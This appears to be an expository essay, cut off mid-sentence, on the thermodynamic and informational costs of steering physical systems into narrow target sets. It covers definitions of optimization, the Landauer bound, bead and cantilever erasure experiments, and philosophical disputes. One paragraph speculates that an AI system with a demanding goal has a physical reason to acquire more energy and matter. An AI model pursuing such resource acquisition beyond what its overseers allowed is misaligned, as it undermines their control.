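# The thermodynamic and informational costs of steering physical systems toward narrow targets

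## What does it mean to steer a system into a narrow target?

To steer a physical system is to bring it from any of many possible starting states into a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. Builders do this when they put up a house. The bricks, beams and pipes may start almost anywhere on the site, but they end up in the arrangement the architect drew, or in one of the slightly different arrangements the owner would also accept. The builders would produce the same house if the bricks had been delivered to the other end of the plot, and they would rebuild a wall that somebody pulled down at night.

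A *state* is a full description of how the system is arranged at one moment. The *target set* contains the states that count as success, which here means every arrangement that matches the plans. The *basin of attraction* is the larger set of starting states from which the system ends up in the target set. The basin is large, but it excludes sites with no living builders and sites where the bricks are already dust.

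*Entropy* measures how many states a system might be in. If a pallet of bricks is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares, its position has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the pallet. When some states are more likely than others, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. A pallet with a 50% chance of being on one particular square, and a 50% chance of being equally likely to be on any of 32 others, has an entropy of 3.5 bits. Physicists often use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), or multiply the nats by Boltzmann's constant k to get joules per kelvin.

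Raising the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by an amount S takes heat equal to T times S. One joule of heat released into air at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) therefore adds about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of entropy.

*Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature T. For a system with energy U and entropy S, it is U − TS. Builders use the free energy in food, diesel and electricity. The air around them also holds a great deal of energy, but they cannot use it to lift a beam because the air is at the same temperature as its surroundings. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* draws this distinction for systems such as a shaken Petri dish and the Earth under the Sun. Energy from a surrounding heat bath has high entropy, while a force that does mechanical or chemical work supplies the low-entropy energy that a living thing usually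 needs to stay alive.

### Two accounts of optimization

The building site comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which places the builders, their food and beds, the lighting, a power source, the materials and the blueprint inside a sealed chamber. Flint calls this an optimizing system, which he defines as a system that tends to evolve towards a target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues towards the same set when perturbed.

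The definition concerns the behavior of the whole system, builders and bricks together, and does not require identifying an agent within it. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. So does a small program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate, because it reaches the same answer even if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

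In dynamical systems theory the target set is called an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. A later review of the essay called the clause about perturbations redundant, because if every state in the basin leads to the target, a push that leaves the system inside the basin doesn't change where it ends up. This is logically correct, but the clause still matters for thermodynamic and informational costs, because each push scatters the system again and something has to undo the scattering.

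An older account, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), measures steering by its result. It ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. This fraction is the chance that a random draw would do at least as well. The *optimization power*, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is a quarter and the optimization power is 2 bits.

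Yudkowsky measures how improbable a single outcome is, while Flint's definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points. Suppose that a pallet should stand on either of two squares out of 64, that it happens to be on one of them already, and that nobody would have moved it had it been elsewhere. Yudkowsky's formula gives log₂(64/2) = 5 bits, but on Flint's definition there is no optimization. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who treats an improbable outcome as evidence that some optimization process produced it, since a coincidence of one in 32 is only weak evidence. The difference matters here because the thermodynamic cost comes from a process that would have brought the pallet to a target square from any of the 64, not from a lucky outcome.

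For that reason the useful quantity is the size of the basin compared with the size of the target set:

bits of narrowing = log₂ (number of states in the basin ÷ number of states in the target set)

A process that moves the pallet from any of 64 squares to one of its two target squares narrows its position by 5 bits. Ten such pallets, each with its own two target squares and none blocking another, give a total of 50 bits, and the chance of placing all ten correctly at random is about one in 10¹⁵. Each halving of the target set or doubling of the basin adds one bit.

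The formula also resolves a well-known problem raised by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions of optimization would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it confines water molecules to far fewer places than they could otherwise reach. Flint answers that the target set and the basin are the same set here. Molecules inside the bottle stay inside, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return, so the narrowing is zero bits.

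The formula equals the fall in entropy only if the system is equally likely to start anywhere in the basin and equally likely to end anywhere in the target set. If the driver always leaves the pallet on the same square, the builders have much less uncertainty to remove than the size of the basin suggests. The result also depends on what counts as a state. Fifty bits describe where ten pallets stand, but not the positions and speeds of the atoms in the bricks, the builders and the air, which can be arranged in vastly more ways.

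### Why something else has to spread

The laws of physics are reversible at the level of individual particles, so from an exact description of a closed system now, one could in principle work out its exact state at any earlier time. Two different states therefore never evolve into the same state, because one could not then tell which of them the system had started in. Since steering means bringing many possible states to few, Daniel C concludes in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that only part of a closed system can be narrowed to fewer states, and that the rest has to compensate.

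Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that is either on or off. Nobody knows which, and a great deal depends on its being on. Forcing it on removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and that bit has to go somewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. To see why, suppose the switch interacts with one nearby atom, which can be calm or excited. Together they have four possible states, which a reversible law must send to four different states. The table shows one such law, ignoring energy.

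| Before | After |
|---|---|
| switch off, atom calm | switch on, atom excited |
| switch on, atom calm | switch on, atom calm |
| switch off, atom excited | switch off, atom calm |
| switch on, atom excited | switch off, atom excited |

If the atom starts out calm, only the first two rows apply, and the switch ends up on in both. The switch and atom together still have two possible states, but the atom's final condition now depends on whether the switch started on or off. The switch has therefore lost its bit of entropy, and the atom has gained one.

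The first two rows of the table use both end states in which the switch is on, so the lower two rows must end with it off. An excited atom therefore leads to the wrong result every time. If the atom is as likely to be excited as calm, the switch finishes on only half the time, and the operation has achieved nothing. Steering needs a second system that is already confined to a narrow set of states, and it uses up that narrowness. A tank of diesel, together with cool air to burn it in, provides this narrowness in bulk.

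For systems that vary continuously, physicists measure volume instead of counting states. They describe a system as one point in *phase space*, which has an axis for every position and momentum coordinate of every particle. Liouville's theorem states that any region of phase space keeps its volume as the system evolves, however much its shape changes. *Jaynes on Entropy*, which presents the reasoning of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, derives the second law of thermodynamics from this theorem. If a machine reliably takes a system from any state fitting description A to some state fitting description B, all of A's volume has to fit inside B, so B must be at least as large. Entropy is the logarithm of the volume, so the entropy of B cannot be lower than that of A.

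So far the total entropy only stays constant, whereas the second law is usually stated as saying that entropy grows. The growth comes from describing the system more coarsely. Daniel C groups the exact states into cells and assumes that the chance of moving from one cell to another depends only on the present cell. Because no two exact states merge, cells of equal size receive as many states as they give up, so the probabilities can't become less even and the entropy can't fall. Suppose there are two equal cells, with a 90 per cent chance that the system is in the first. If a fifth of each cell's contents moves to the other in one step, the chances become 74 and 26 per cent, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits.

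An agent can therefore narrow the range of states of one part of the world by moving entropy into the surroundings as heat or into its own memory. If it already has information about the system, it can use that instead. Moving entropy out as heat releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, a limit known as the Landauer bound.

### Does any closed system qualify?

This is a problem for the sealed chamber, and Flint saw part of it. If the chamber stays shut long enough, the power source runs down, the materials decay, and eventually only a uniform gas is left where the house was. Flint concedes that, in this sense, no optimizing systems exist, but doesn't consider this a serious challenge, since people can describe a thermostat without adding that the house will eventually fall to dust. Flint still suggests either assuming that each system has an external power source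 or setting a time limit, so that something counts as an optimizing system if it tends towards its target set until some time T.

A reader objected in the comments under the essay that the difficulty arises well before the distant future, because entropy rises from the first moment. No closed physical system therefore ever has a target set smaller than its basin. A growing tree isn't a counterexample, because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat and so isn't closed. The reader instead proposed a mushroom growing in a sealed container of dirt, air and fungal spores. The atoms can form a grown mushroom in vastly more ways than they can form the nutrient-rich dirt it came from, so the system has spread out over more possible arrangements of its atoms.

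Another reader accepted the point and rewrote Flint's first repair. In this version, the system needs a low-entropy power source and an entropy sink for the disorder, and a system with X bits of optimization power has to send at least X bits into the sink. The reader admitted to not knowing statistical mechanics and doubted whether anyone could define the source and the sink rigorously.

The X-bit rule holds if we have no information about the system beforehand, and it follows from the same counting as the table above. It also shows which of the two repairs is effective. A time limit solves the problem of decay but not that of the mushroom, because the number of atomic states is no smaller after an hour than at the start. A power source also needs a sink, because a chamber that takes in electricity and lets nothing out gets hotter. The Earth avoids this by radiating away about as much energy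 as it receives from the Sun, in a form with much higher entropy.

The sink can be inside the chamber, though. Flint in one place describes the configuration of "some part of the universe" moving towards the target, and under that wording the objection doesn't rule out the house or the mushroom. The layout of the bricks becomes narrower while the air and the walls take up the entropy. Yudkowsky relied on the same division in 2008. People care about the switch and not about the photon, and if they cared equally about every variable in the universe, they couldn't optimize. The objecting reader had considered redrawing the space of states to suit human intuition, but saw no rigorous way to do it. The choice of variables probably does have to come from outside physics, from whoever picks the target. Once that choice is made, the number of bits is well defined.

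Flint's verdict that the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system fits this reading. The universe drifts towards states of maximum entropy, but nearly all possible states are of that kind, so they are not a narrow target. If the target set held 99.9999 per cent of the basin, the narrowing would come to about a millionth of a bit. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group working on the problem, notes that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. It suggests that optimization may be a temporary property in systems whose states eventually spread out everywhere.

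On the X-bit rule, halving the target set means one more bit to get rid of. Yet a ball settles at the lowest point of a valley using only the energy it had from its starting height, and other targets that look extremely narrow also turn out to take little energy to reach. So it is an open question whether narrower targets inherently require more free energy, and if so how much. It is also unclear whether any such requirement matters for AI. *Defining optimization* traces the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimize their environment strongly. If that takes free energy in proportion to how narrow the goal is, then an AI system with a demanding goal has a physical reason to acquire more energy and matter. But at 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the amount might be far too small to affect any decision.

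## What is the least energy needed to reduce a system's possible states?

The simplest steering task has two possible starting states and one target state. An example is a microscopic bead in water whose potential energy has two valleys of equal depth with a ridge between them, which physicists call a double well. Water molecules constantly jostle the bead, but the ridge is so high that the bead almost never crosses it. The bead is equally likely to start in either well, and the operator has to get it into the left one without knowing where it started, so the same steps have to work in both cases.

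A bead like this can store one bit, with left standing for 0 and right for 1. Moving the bead to the left, whichever side it starts on, resets the bit to 0, which most of the literature calls erasure. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out how much heat this must produce. For a random bit, the minimum is kT ln 2, called the Landauer bound. Landauer's principle is the claim that no reset can release less on average.

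### Moving the bead to the left

The operator first lowers the ridge, which takes almost no work if the ridge is narrow, because the bead is rarely on top of it. The bead then wanders between the two wells, and its position soon no longer depends on where it started.

Next the operator tilts the landscape by slowly raising the right well. When the right well is higher than the left by an energy E, the bead spends a fraction 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)) of its time there. Raising the well a little further, by dE, takes work only while the bead is in it, so the average work is that fraction times dE. Adding up all the small steps gives

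W = ∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2.

The operator has done 99% of the work by the time the right well is 5kT higher than the left, when the bead is in the right well less than 1% of the time. The operator then raises the ridge, which traps the bead on the left, and lowers the right well to its old height. Lowering it neither takes nor returns any work because the well is empty.

Each time the bead drops from the raised well into the left one, it releases the energy difference into the water as heat. The landscape and the bead's average energy are the same at the end as at the start, so all the work has become heat. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules and kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about the energy that one electron gains from a voltage of 18 millivolts.

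No sequence of moves can use less energy if the second law holds. The bead's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero, so the water's entropy has to rise by at least k ln 2, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, reaches the same figure with a single gas molecule in a box. The operator removes a partition from the middle and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the volume has halved. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT/V, so the compression takes kT ln 2 of work.

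### More bits and uneven odds

Resetting n independent random bits releases at least n times the minimum heat for one bit. Narrowing the positions of the previous section's ten pallets by 50 bits therefore releases at least about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

Erasing bits takes less energy at minimum when the bits depend on one another. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, considers seven identical copies of a tape of coin tosses. Subtracting one copy from another, digit by digit, leaves a tape of zeros, and a sufficiently slow machine can do this with arbitrarily little dissipation. This method can blank six of the tapes. Erasing the seventh must release kT ln 2 per bit because no other copy remains to subtract from it.

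Uneven odds also lower the minimum. If the bead starts on the left with probability p, the bound is kT ln 2 multiplied by the entropy of its position in bits. For odds of 90 to 10, that is 0.47 bits, or 0.33kT. But the moves described above would still take the full 0.69kT, because lowering the ridge lets the odds drift to 50–50 before the tilting begins. To use less energy, the operator has to reshape the wells first so that thermal jostling maintains the 90–10 split when the ridge is lowered.

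Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer measured this saving with a micron-sized bead in *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017). When the odds were one to two, slow erasure took 0.58 ± 0.07 kT, where the theory predicts 0.64 kT. The cruder method took kT ln 2 whatever the odds. An operator therefore saves energy only by knowing the odds and designing the process around them.

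The wells also need not be the same size. A bead in a wide well has more possible positions than a bead in a narrow one, and Sagawa's general formula includes this entropy within each well. If the left well is four times as wide as the right, a bead that ends up there has as much entropy as it had at the start, when nobody knew which well it was in, so the minimum heat is zero. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing an asymmetric bit took less than kT ln 2. Counting the labels on a system's states is therefore not enough to find the minimum heat for steering it, because two labels can become one without releasing heat if the remaining label covers enough physical states.

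### Heat, work and entropy production

Work is the energy the operator puts in, and heat is the energy that goes into the water. The two are equal in the reset of a symmetric bit, but in general they differ. Entropy production is the total change in the entropy of the bead and the water, which is the heat divided by T plus the change in the bead's entropy. The second law requires only that this total is not negative.

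The table gives averages for four processes, with work and heat in units of kT and entropy in units of k.

| Process | Work done | Heat released | Entropy produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erasure of a random bit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same moves on a bit whose value is known | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Slow erasure run backwards | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Random bead falls into a left well that is 20kT deeper | 0 | 10 | 9.3 |

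Like the ball in the valley, the falling bead needs no push, but it releases far more heat than the minimum. The least work any process requires is the rise in the system's free energy. The falling bead's free energy drops by 9.3kT, so a more careful process could have extracted that much work. A system can therefore reach a narrow target without outside energy if the target's energy is low enough. Reusing the device does take outside energy, because the bead has to be lifted back up.

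Slow erasure moves the bit's entropy into the water without increasing the total, so it is *thermodynamically reversible*. Starting with the bead on the left, the operator can reverse the moves and convert kT ln 2 of heat from the water back into work. The bead is then equally likely to be on either side, as it was before the erasure, but it may not be on the side where it started. An operation is *logically reversible* only if its input can be determined from its output, and erasure always gives 0. Sagawa concludes that a slow enough erasure is both thermodynamically reversible and logically irreversible.

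The same moves are wasteful when the bit is known because, as Bennett explains, a known bit has no entropy to lose, so nothing offsets the k ln 2 that the water gains. The loss happens when the ridge comes down and the bead spreads into a well it could have stayed out of. Most bits inside a computer are known in this sense. A computed bit may look random by itself, but other bits in the machine determine its value, and resetting it without using them discards their correlation. Frank (2019) interprets Landauer's principle as being about this loss of correlated information, since moving entropy from one place to another need not create any.

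### Computing without erasing

In 1949 John von Neumann asserted that a computer must dissipate at least kT ln 2 for every elementary decision. Landauer narrowed the claim to logically irreversible operations, whose inputs can't always be recovered from their outputs. AND is irreversible because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, but the input of NOT can always be recovered. Ordinary programs consist largely of irreversible operations. A machine could save the information these operations discard, but that seemed only to postpone the erasure until its memory was full.

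Bennett found a way around this in 1973. The machine runs the program while recording on a spare tape enough information to undo each step. It then copies the answer onto a blank tape, which is reversible because a blank tape has known contents. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which restores the original input and clears the record, leaving only the input and the copied answer. The running time doesn't grow by much, but the record may need a great deal of temporary memory. The method can clear the record reversibly because the input and the program determine every entry, so it wouldn't work on a tape of coin tosses.

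Bennett describes two kinds of machine that might approach zero dissipation. In one, designed by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, hard balls collide with each other and with fixed mirrors. It would lose no energy in principle, but small errors double at each collision, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ ruins the computation after a few dozen collisions. The other kind relies on thermal jostling and a weak push forward, and it dissipates less energy the slower it runs. The enzymes that copy DNA and RNA work in a similar way, dissipating 20 to 100kT for each unit they add.

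There is no minimum energy for planning where ten pallets should go, but there can be one for moving them. A machine could store a record of where each pallet started, but running the process backwards to clear the record would also put the pallets back. To leave the pallets in their new positions and end with an empty memory, the machine has to erase the record.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

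Nobody tested Landauer's principle for fifty years, largely because the heat involved is so small. Experiments became possible when physicists learned to shape the energy landscape around a single particle and to calculate work and heat from the particle's recorded path and the forces acting on it.

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with a silica bead two micrometers across. A laser jumping between two points 10,000 times a second created the two wells. The team lowered the barrier from more than 8kT to 2.2kT in one second, tilted the landscape by moving the water cell, and restored the barrier in another second. The tilting took much longer, 25 seconds in one series. The average heat released, measured over more than 600 cycles, fell towards kT ln 2 as the cycles got longer.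 Some single cycles released less, or even absorbed heat, because random thermal motion happened to help move the bead.

Even at best, about 5% of these resets failed. The minimum energy for an imperfect reset is lower, roughly 0.5kT at that failure rate, so the match with kT ln 2 depended on corrections. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) also recovered the bound using the Jarzynski equality, which derives a free-energy difference from how work varies between repeated runs.

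Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) reported a cleaner test in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. A camera located a 200-nanometer fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied the electric force that a double well would have exerted at that spot. The barrier between the wells was 13 kT high, which prevented accidental crossings and allowed complete erasure. The researchers ran cycles of different lengths, including about 8, 15 and 38 seconds, and extrapolated to infinitely slow operation. The resulting work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, or about 0.693 kT.

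They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting, so the particle could end on either side. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most persuasive part of the experiment because it links the energy used to halving the possible states rather than to handling the particle.

Recent tests use a cantilever, a tiny springboard whose tip trembles by about a nanometer. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that slow resets, lasting around a fifth of a second, come within 1% of the bound. Faster resets take more work.

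Dago and Bellon (2026) used a similar device in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* to erase a bit with 0.54kT of work, 78% of the bound. They added a delay to the electronics that generate the two wells, so the circuit switched wells only after the tip had gone slightly past the midpoint. Every late switch drew some energy out of the cantilever and cooled it. Dago and Bellon don't consider this a violation of the bound, because the circuit has to store which well the tip came from to apply the delay in the right direction, and the measured work leaves out the energy needed to clear that information. With a very long delay, the measured work would be zero, but the circuit would then hold the whole bit, and erasing it there would take kT ln 2 of work.

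All these figures cover only the particle or the cantilever. In the 2012 experiment, the laser alone emitted nearly 0.4 joules during a 25-second tilt, about 10²⁰ times the Landauer bound.

### Objections to the principle

In the notebook page *Landauer's Principle* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi sees a huge logical gap in the claim that the 2012 experiment verified the principle. He is right that failing to beat the bound with one bead doesn't show that no system could beat it. Experiments can show that real devices come close to the bound, but the claim that nothing goes below it depends on a proof, and philosophers of physics have been arguing about the proofs since the late 1990s.

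Landauer's principle is best known for its use in explaining why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules to get work from heat alone, can't break the second law. John Earman and John Norton objected to this explanation in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, by the physicist Owen Maroney, they argued that the explanation is circular if it assumes that the demon obeys the second law. If it instead treats Landauer's principle as a separate law of nature, that law needs separate evidence. Similar reasoning had already misled Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin, who concluded from the second law that measurement must dissipate energy. Bennett later described measurements with no minimum dissipation.

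Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, considers this the strongest objection. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but still finds it useful for explaining which operations must dissipate energy. The circularity matters when defending the second law against Maxwell's demon, but not when working out the energy needed to steer a system, because there we can assume the second law holds.

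Norton and the philosopher Orly Shenker also dispute the entropy that the derivation assigns to the bit. The bead can't leave its well while the ridge is up, so they hold that its thermodynamic entropy depends only on the room it has in that well, not on whether anyone knows which well it is in. Maroney doubts that this objection damages the better proofs. Barbara Piechocinska's proof from 2000 doesn't need a thermodynamic entropy for the memory. The bound on the average heat follows from assuming that the heat bath starts in thermal equilibrium and that one law of motion governs memory and bath together, whichever state the memory starts in. Assuming a single law is natural for steering, because the process has to reach the target from anywhere in the basin.

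Maroney's own criticism, from 2005, is that logical irreversibility doesn't imply thermodynamic irreversibility, as the slow erasure of a random bit shows. Destroying information doesn't in itself require work either. If someone removes the partition from the one-molecule box, waits, and puts it back, the old bit is gone and nobody has done any work. But the molecule may now be on either side, and bringing it to a chosen side does require work.

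James Ladyman and three colleagues answered both Norton and Maroney in 2007 with a proof that explicitly assumes a statistical form of the second law. Suppose a device could reset a bit using less than kT ln 2 of work. One could trap a molecule in half of a box, record which half, let the molecule push the partition and do kT ln 2 of work, and then use less than that to reset the record. Repeating this would turn heat into work on average, which their version of the second law forbids. They conclude that logically irreversible operations are thermodynamically irreversible. Much of the disagreement with Maroney seems to be about the first two rows of the table above, and whether a bit of unknown value has entropy to lose.

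Norton replied that the operations allowed in this proof could be combined into a device that breaks the second law and erases data without dissipating heat, which would make the proof's assumptions inconsistent. In 2013, Ladyman and Katie Robertson denied that the operations can be combined in that way.

Norton's most far-reaching argument is that thermal fluctuations prevent nearly reversible processes from finishing reliably at the molecular scale. Norton (2024) describes the neglect of these fluctuations as the most serious failure in this literature, and *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) continues the dispute. A nearly reversible process has almost nothing pushing it forward, so random molecular motion carries it backward about as often as forward. If a molecule can move freely between the start and end of a step, the free energy at the end must be lower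 by kT ln 19, or about 2.9kT, for the molecule to be there 95% of the time. That is about four times the Landauer bound, and it applies even to steps that discard no information. The minimum energy would then depend on the number of steps rather than the logical operations they perform.

Shalizi, who is otherwise sympathetic to Norton, argues that Norton's mathematics shows that every stage of a reversible computation must be equally probable, but not that the stages come in random order. For example, the hand of a clock is equally likely to be at any hour, but it still passes through the hours in sequence.

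Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) responds to the challenge by proving the lower bound of kT ln 2 per bit in a way that accounts for fluctuations and doesn't assume that reversible processes exist. If Norton is right, real processes must dissipate more than this, which is consistent with the bound. Myrvold and Norton have since agreed in a joint note that their analyses are compatible. The experiments don't settle how much more dissipation is necessary, because the bead's own dissipation came within a few percent of the bound while a large, wasteful apparatus suppressed the fluctuations.

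A lower bound survives, but only under certain conditions. The heat bath has to start in thermal equilibrium and interact only weakly with the system, which may fail for quantum systems at very low temperatures. Everything else in the surroundings has to return to its original condition, because otherwise the entropy could go somewhere other than heat, such as the position of a shoe dropped on the floor, an example Maroney gives. Under these conditions, and without information about where the system started, making a target a thousand times smaller adds about ten bits to the required entropy reduction and, at room temperature, at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat.

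## How does the cost depend on the target, the deadline and the permitted error?

When the bead's two wells have the same depth and width, the minimum work needed to bring it to one side depends only on how much uncertainty the operator has to remove. Most targets also differ in energy from the states around them, and that difference can affect the minimum work by many orders of magnitude more than the uncertainty does.

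### The general minimum

As the previous section noted, the least work that any process needs is the rise in the system's free energy. For a system surrounded by a heat bath at temperature T, this means

work ≥ ΔE − TΔS

where ΔE is the change in the system's mean energy and ΔS the change in its entropy. The rule takes two steps to derive. Energy is conserved, so ΔE equals the work done on the system plus the heat Q that flows into it. The bath loses entropy Q/T in the process, and the total entropy can't fall, so ΔS is at least Q/T. Substituting for Q gives the rule. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, prove it for any starting state and any final state, however far either is from thermal equilibrium.

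The right-hand side is the change in *nonequilibrium free energy*, free energy calculated from the system's actual probabilities. In Landauer's case, every state has the same energy, so ΔE is zero and removing one random bit takes kT ln 2. More exactly, the states need equal free energies, as *Transforming Metastable Memories* (2018) explains, since their wells can also differ in width.

Free energy is lowest at thermal equilibrium. Anywhere else it is higher by kT times Σ p ln(p/p_eq), where p is the actual probability of each state and p_eq its probability at equilibrium. This gives a convenient formula for steering. Suppose that the energy landscape is the same at the end as at the start, and let P be the chance that the system would be in the target set at thermal equilibrium. The cheapest way to be in the target is to keep the equilibrium proportions inside it and leave nothing outside,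 and the sum then equals ln(1/P). So

minimum work = kT ln(1/P) − free energy the system already has above equilibrium.

When the wells are equal, P is 1/2 and the bead starts at equilibrium, so confining it to the left well takes at least kT ln 2 of work. When the left well is four times as wide as the right one, P is 0.8, and confining the bead there from equilibrium would take at least 0.22kT. But a bead that starts with 50–50 odds is out of equilibrium, and its free energy is above the equilibrium value by the same 0.22kT. The minimum work is therefore zero, as the previous section found by counting entropy within the wells.

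A system that starts out of equilibrium can therefore supply some of the work itself. Ciampini, Wenzl and colleagues (2021) apply the general rule to a memory that starts out of equilibrium in *Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound*. A controller's information about the system's state also lowers the minimum work, by kT per nat, according to Sagawa and Ueda (2013) in *Role of Mutual Information in Entropy Production under Information Exchanges*.

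### Is a narrower target always more expensive?

A one-kilogram ball starts about a meter up the side of a valley, anywhere along 100 meters of slope, and comes to rest within one particular millimeter at the bottom. Its position has narrowed by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 bits. On flat ground, that narrowing would take at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. In the valley, the ball loses 9.8 joules on the way down, 2 × 10²⁰ times that minimum, and friction turns all of it into heat. Without friction, the ball would roll up the other side and never settle.

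In the formula, P is practically 1 for the ball. If the valley floor has a radius of curvature of one meter, thermal jostling at room temperature moves the ball only about 0.02 nanometers from the lowest point, so tightening the target from a meter to a millimeter adds nothing to the minimum work. The minimum starts to rise only when the target is narrower than the range of this motion, and each halving of its width then adds about kT ln 2.

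Freezing water is a less obvious case because so much entropy has to leave the system. When 18 grams of water freeze, the molecules settle into a lattice and their entropy falls by about 22 joules per kelvin, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits. They also release about 6,000 joules of heat. At −10 °C this heat adds 22.8 joules per kelvin to the surroundings, slightly more than the water loses, so the ice needs no work to form. At +10 °C the same heat adds only 21.2 joules per kelvin, and making the ice takes at least 220 joules of work, which is why people need freezers. The target is equally narrow at both temperatures. (Very pure water can stay liquid at −10 °C for a long time if nothing starts a crystal. A fall in free energy makes an outcome possible, but not necessarily quick.)

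Burning a library of 10,000 books raises entropy. If we count only the order of the books, fire is a powerful way of steering, because it turns all 10,000! possible orders, about 118,000 bits, into the same heap of ash. That outcome looks narrow only because the word "ash" covers so many physical states. The atoms in ash, smoke and hot gas have vastly more possible arrangements than the atoms in paper, and burning paper releases roughly 15 million joules per kilogram.

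Squeezing N molecules of an ideal gas into half their volume takes at least NkT ln 2 of work. The molecules have the same energy wherever they are, so only the entropy term contributes. For a liter of air at atmospheric pressure, the minimum is about 70 joules. Esposito and Van den Broeck use the same gas to show how easily free energy is lost. If someone removes the wall and lets the gas spread, the whole NkT ln 2 is lost, but the operator gets all of it back if the gas slowly pushes out a piston instead.

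Ouldridge, Brittain and ten Wolde (2018), in *The power of being explicit*, stress this difference between free energy and energy. Energy is always conserved, whereas a system's free energy can drop with no other consequence. The drop can also drive a rise in another system's free energy. For example, a ball rolling downhill could turn a pump that compresses the gas.

Shrinking a given target never lowers the minimum work, because removing states from a target set can't raise P. It may leave the minimum unchanged, as with the ball. When neither target lies inside the other, the narrower one can easily require less work.

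### Narrow in which description?

One reader of Flint's essay pointed out that adding variables to a system's description can make it look like a powerful optimizer. Adding a thousand dummy bits, each defined to return to zero at every step, makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger but leaves the target the same size, so the narrowing grows by 1,000 bits. The reader thought that requiring the simplest description might help, but that the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions.

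Thermodynamics removes part of this problem, because padding the basin with states that never occur doesn't change the minimum work, even though it changes the number of bits in the set-counting formula. If the extra bits exist only on paper, they have no entropy, and setting them to zero takes no work. If they are real memory cells, the minimum depends on how likely each value is. Resetting a thousand random cells at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, but cells that always contain zero have no entropy, so their minimum is zero.

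Whether a target counts as narrow still depends on how the system is described. A metal bar that is hot at one end will even out to a uniform temperature. This final state is narrow if the bar is described by the temperature at each point, because a huge range of starting patterns leads to that single pattern, but it is broad if the description includes what every atom is doing, because far more atomic states correspond to uniform temperature than to any other pattern. If each half of the bar takes 100 joules to warm by one kelvin, and the halves start at 290 and 310 kelvin, then evening out raises the bar's entropy by 0.11 joules per kelvin, or about 10²² bits. An engine running between the two halves could have extracted about 33 joules of work.

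We therefore cannot assign a definite physical cost to reaching a "narrow" target without specifying which physical states each label covers, their energies, and their initial probabilities.

### How the minimum grows with the narrowing

Once those are fixed, and if energy plays no part, the minimum work grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the target is narrowed. A liter of gas at a millionth of atmospheric pressure and 300 kelvin contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Compressing it into one cubic centimeter, 1/1,000 of its starting volume, takes at least NkT ln 1,000, or 0.70 millijoules. Compressing it into one cubic millimeter, a target a thousand times smaller, only doubles the minimum work, to 1.40 millijoules.

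For a single molecule, the two figures are 6.9kT and 13.8kT. Multiplying them by the number of molecules gives the figures for the gas. Confining one molecule to half the box narrows its position by one bit, so confining all of them narrows the gas by 2.4 × 10¹⁶ bits, which makes the target smaller than the basin by a factor of 2 raised to that power. The minimum cost grows only logarithmically with how tightly a target constrains each variable, but in direct proportion to the number of independent variables it constrains.

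### Deadlines

Every minimum so far assumes that the operator can take as long as necessary. A bead moving through water at speed v meets a drag force γv, where γ is its friction coefficient. To move it a distance L in a time τ, the operator has to push with a force of γL/τ. This adds γL²/τ of work, so halving the time doubles the extra work.

For erasing a bit, Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, derive limits on the least work W that any control of the energy landscape can achieve:

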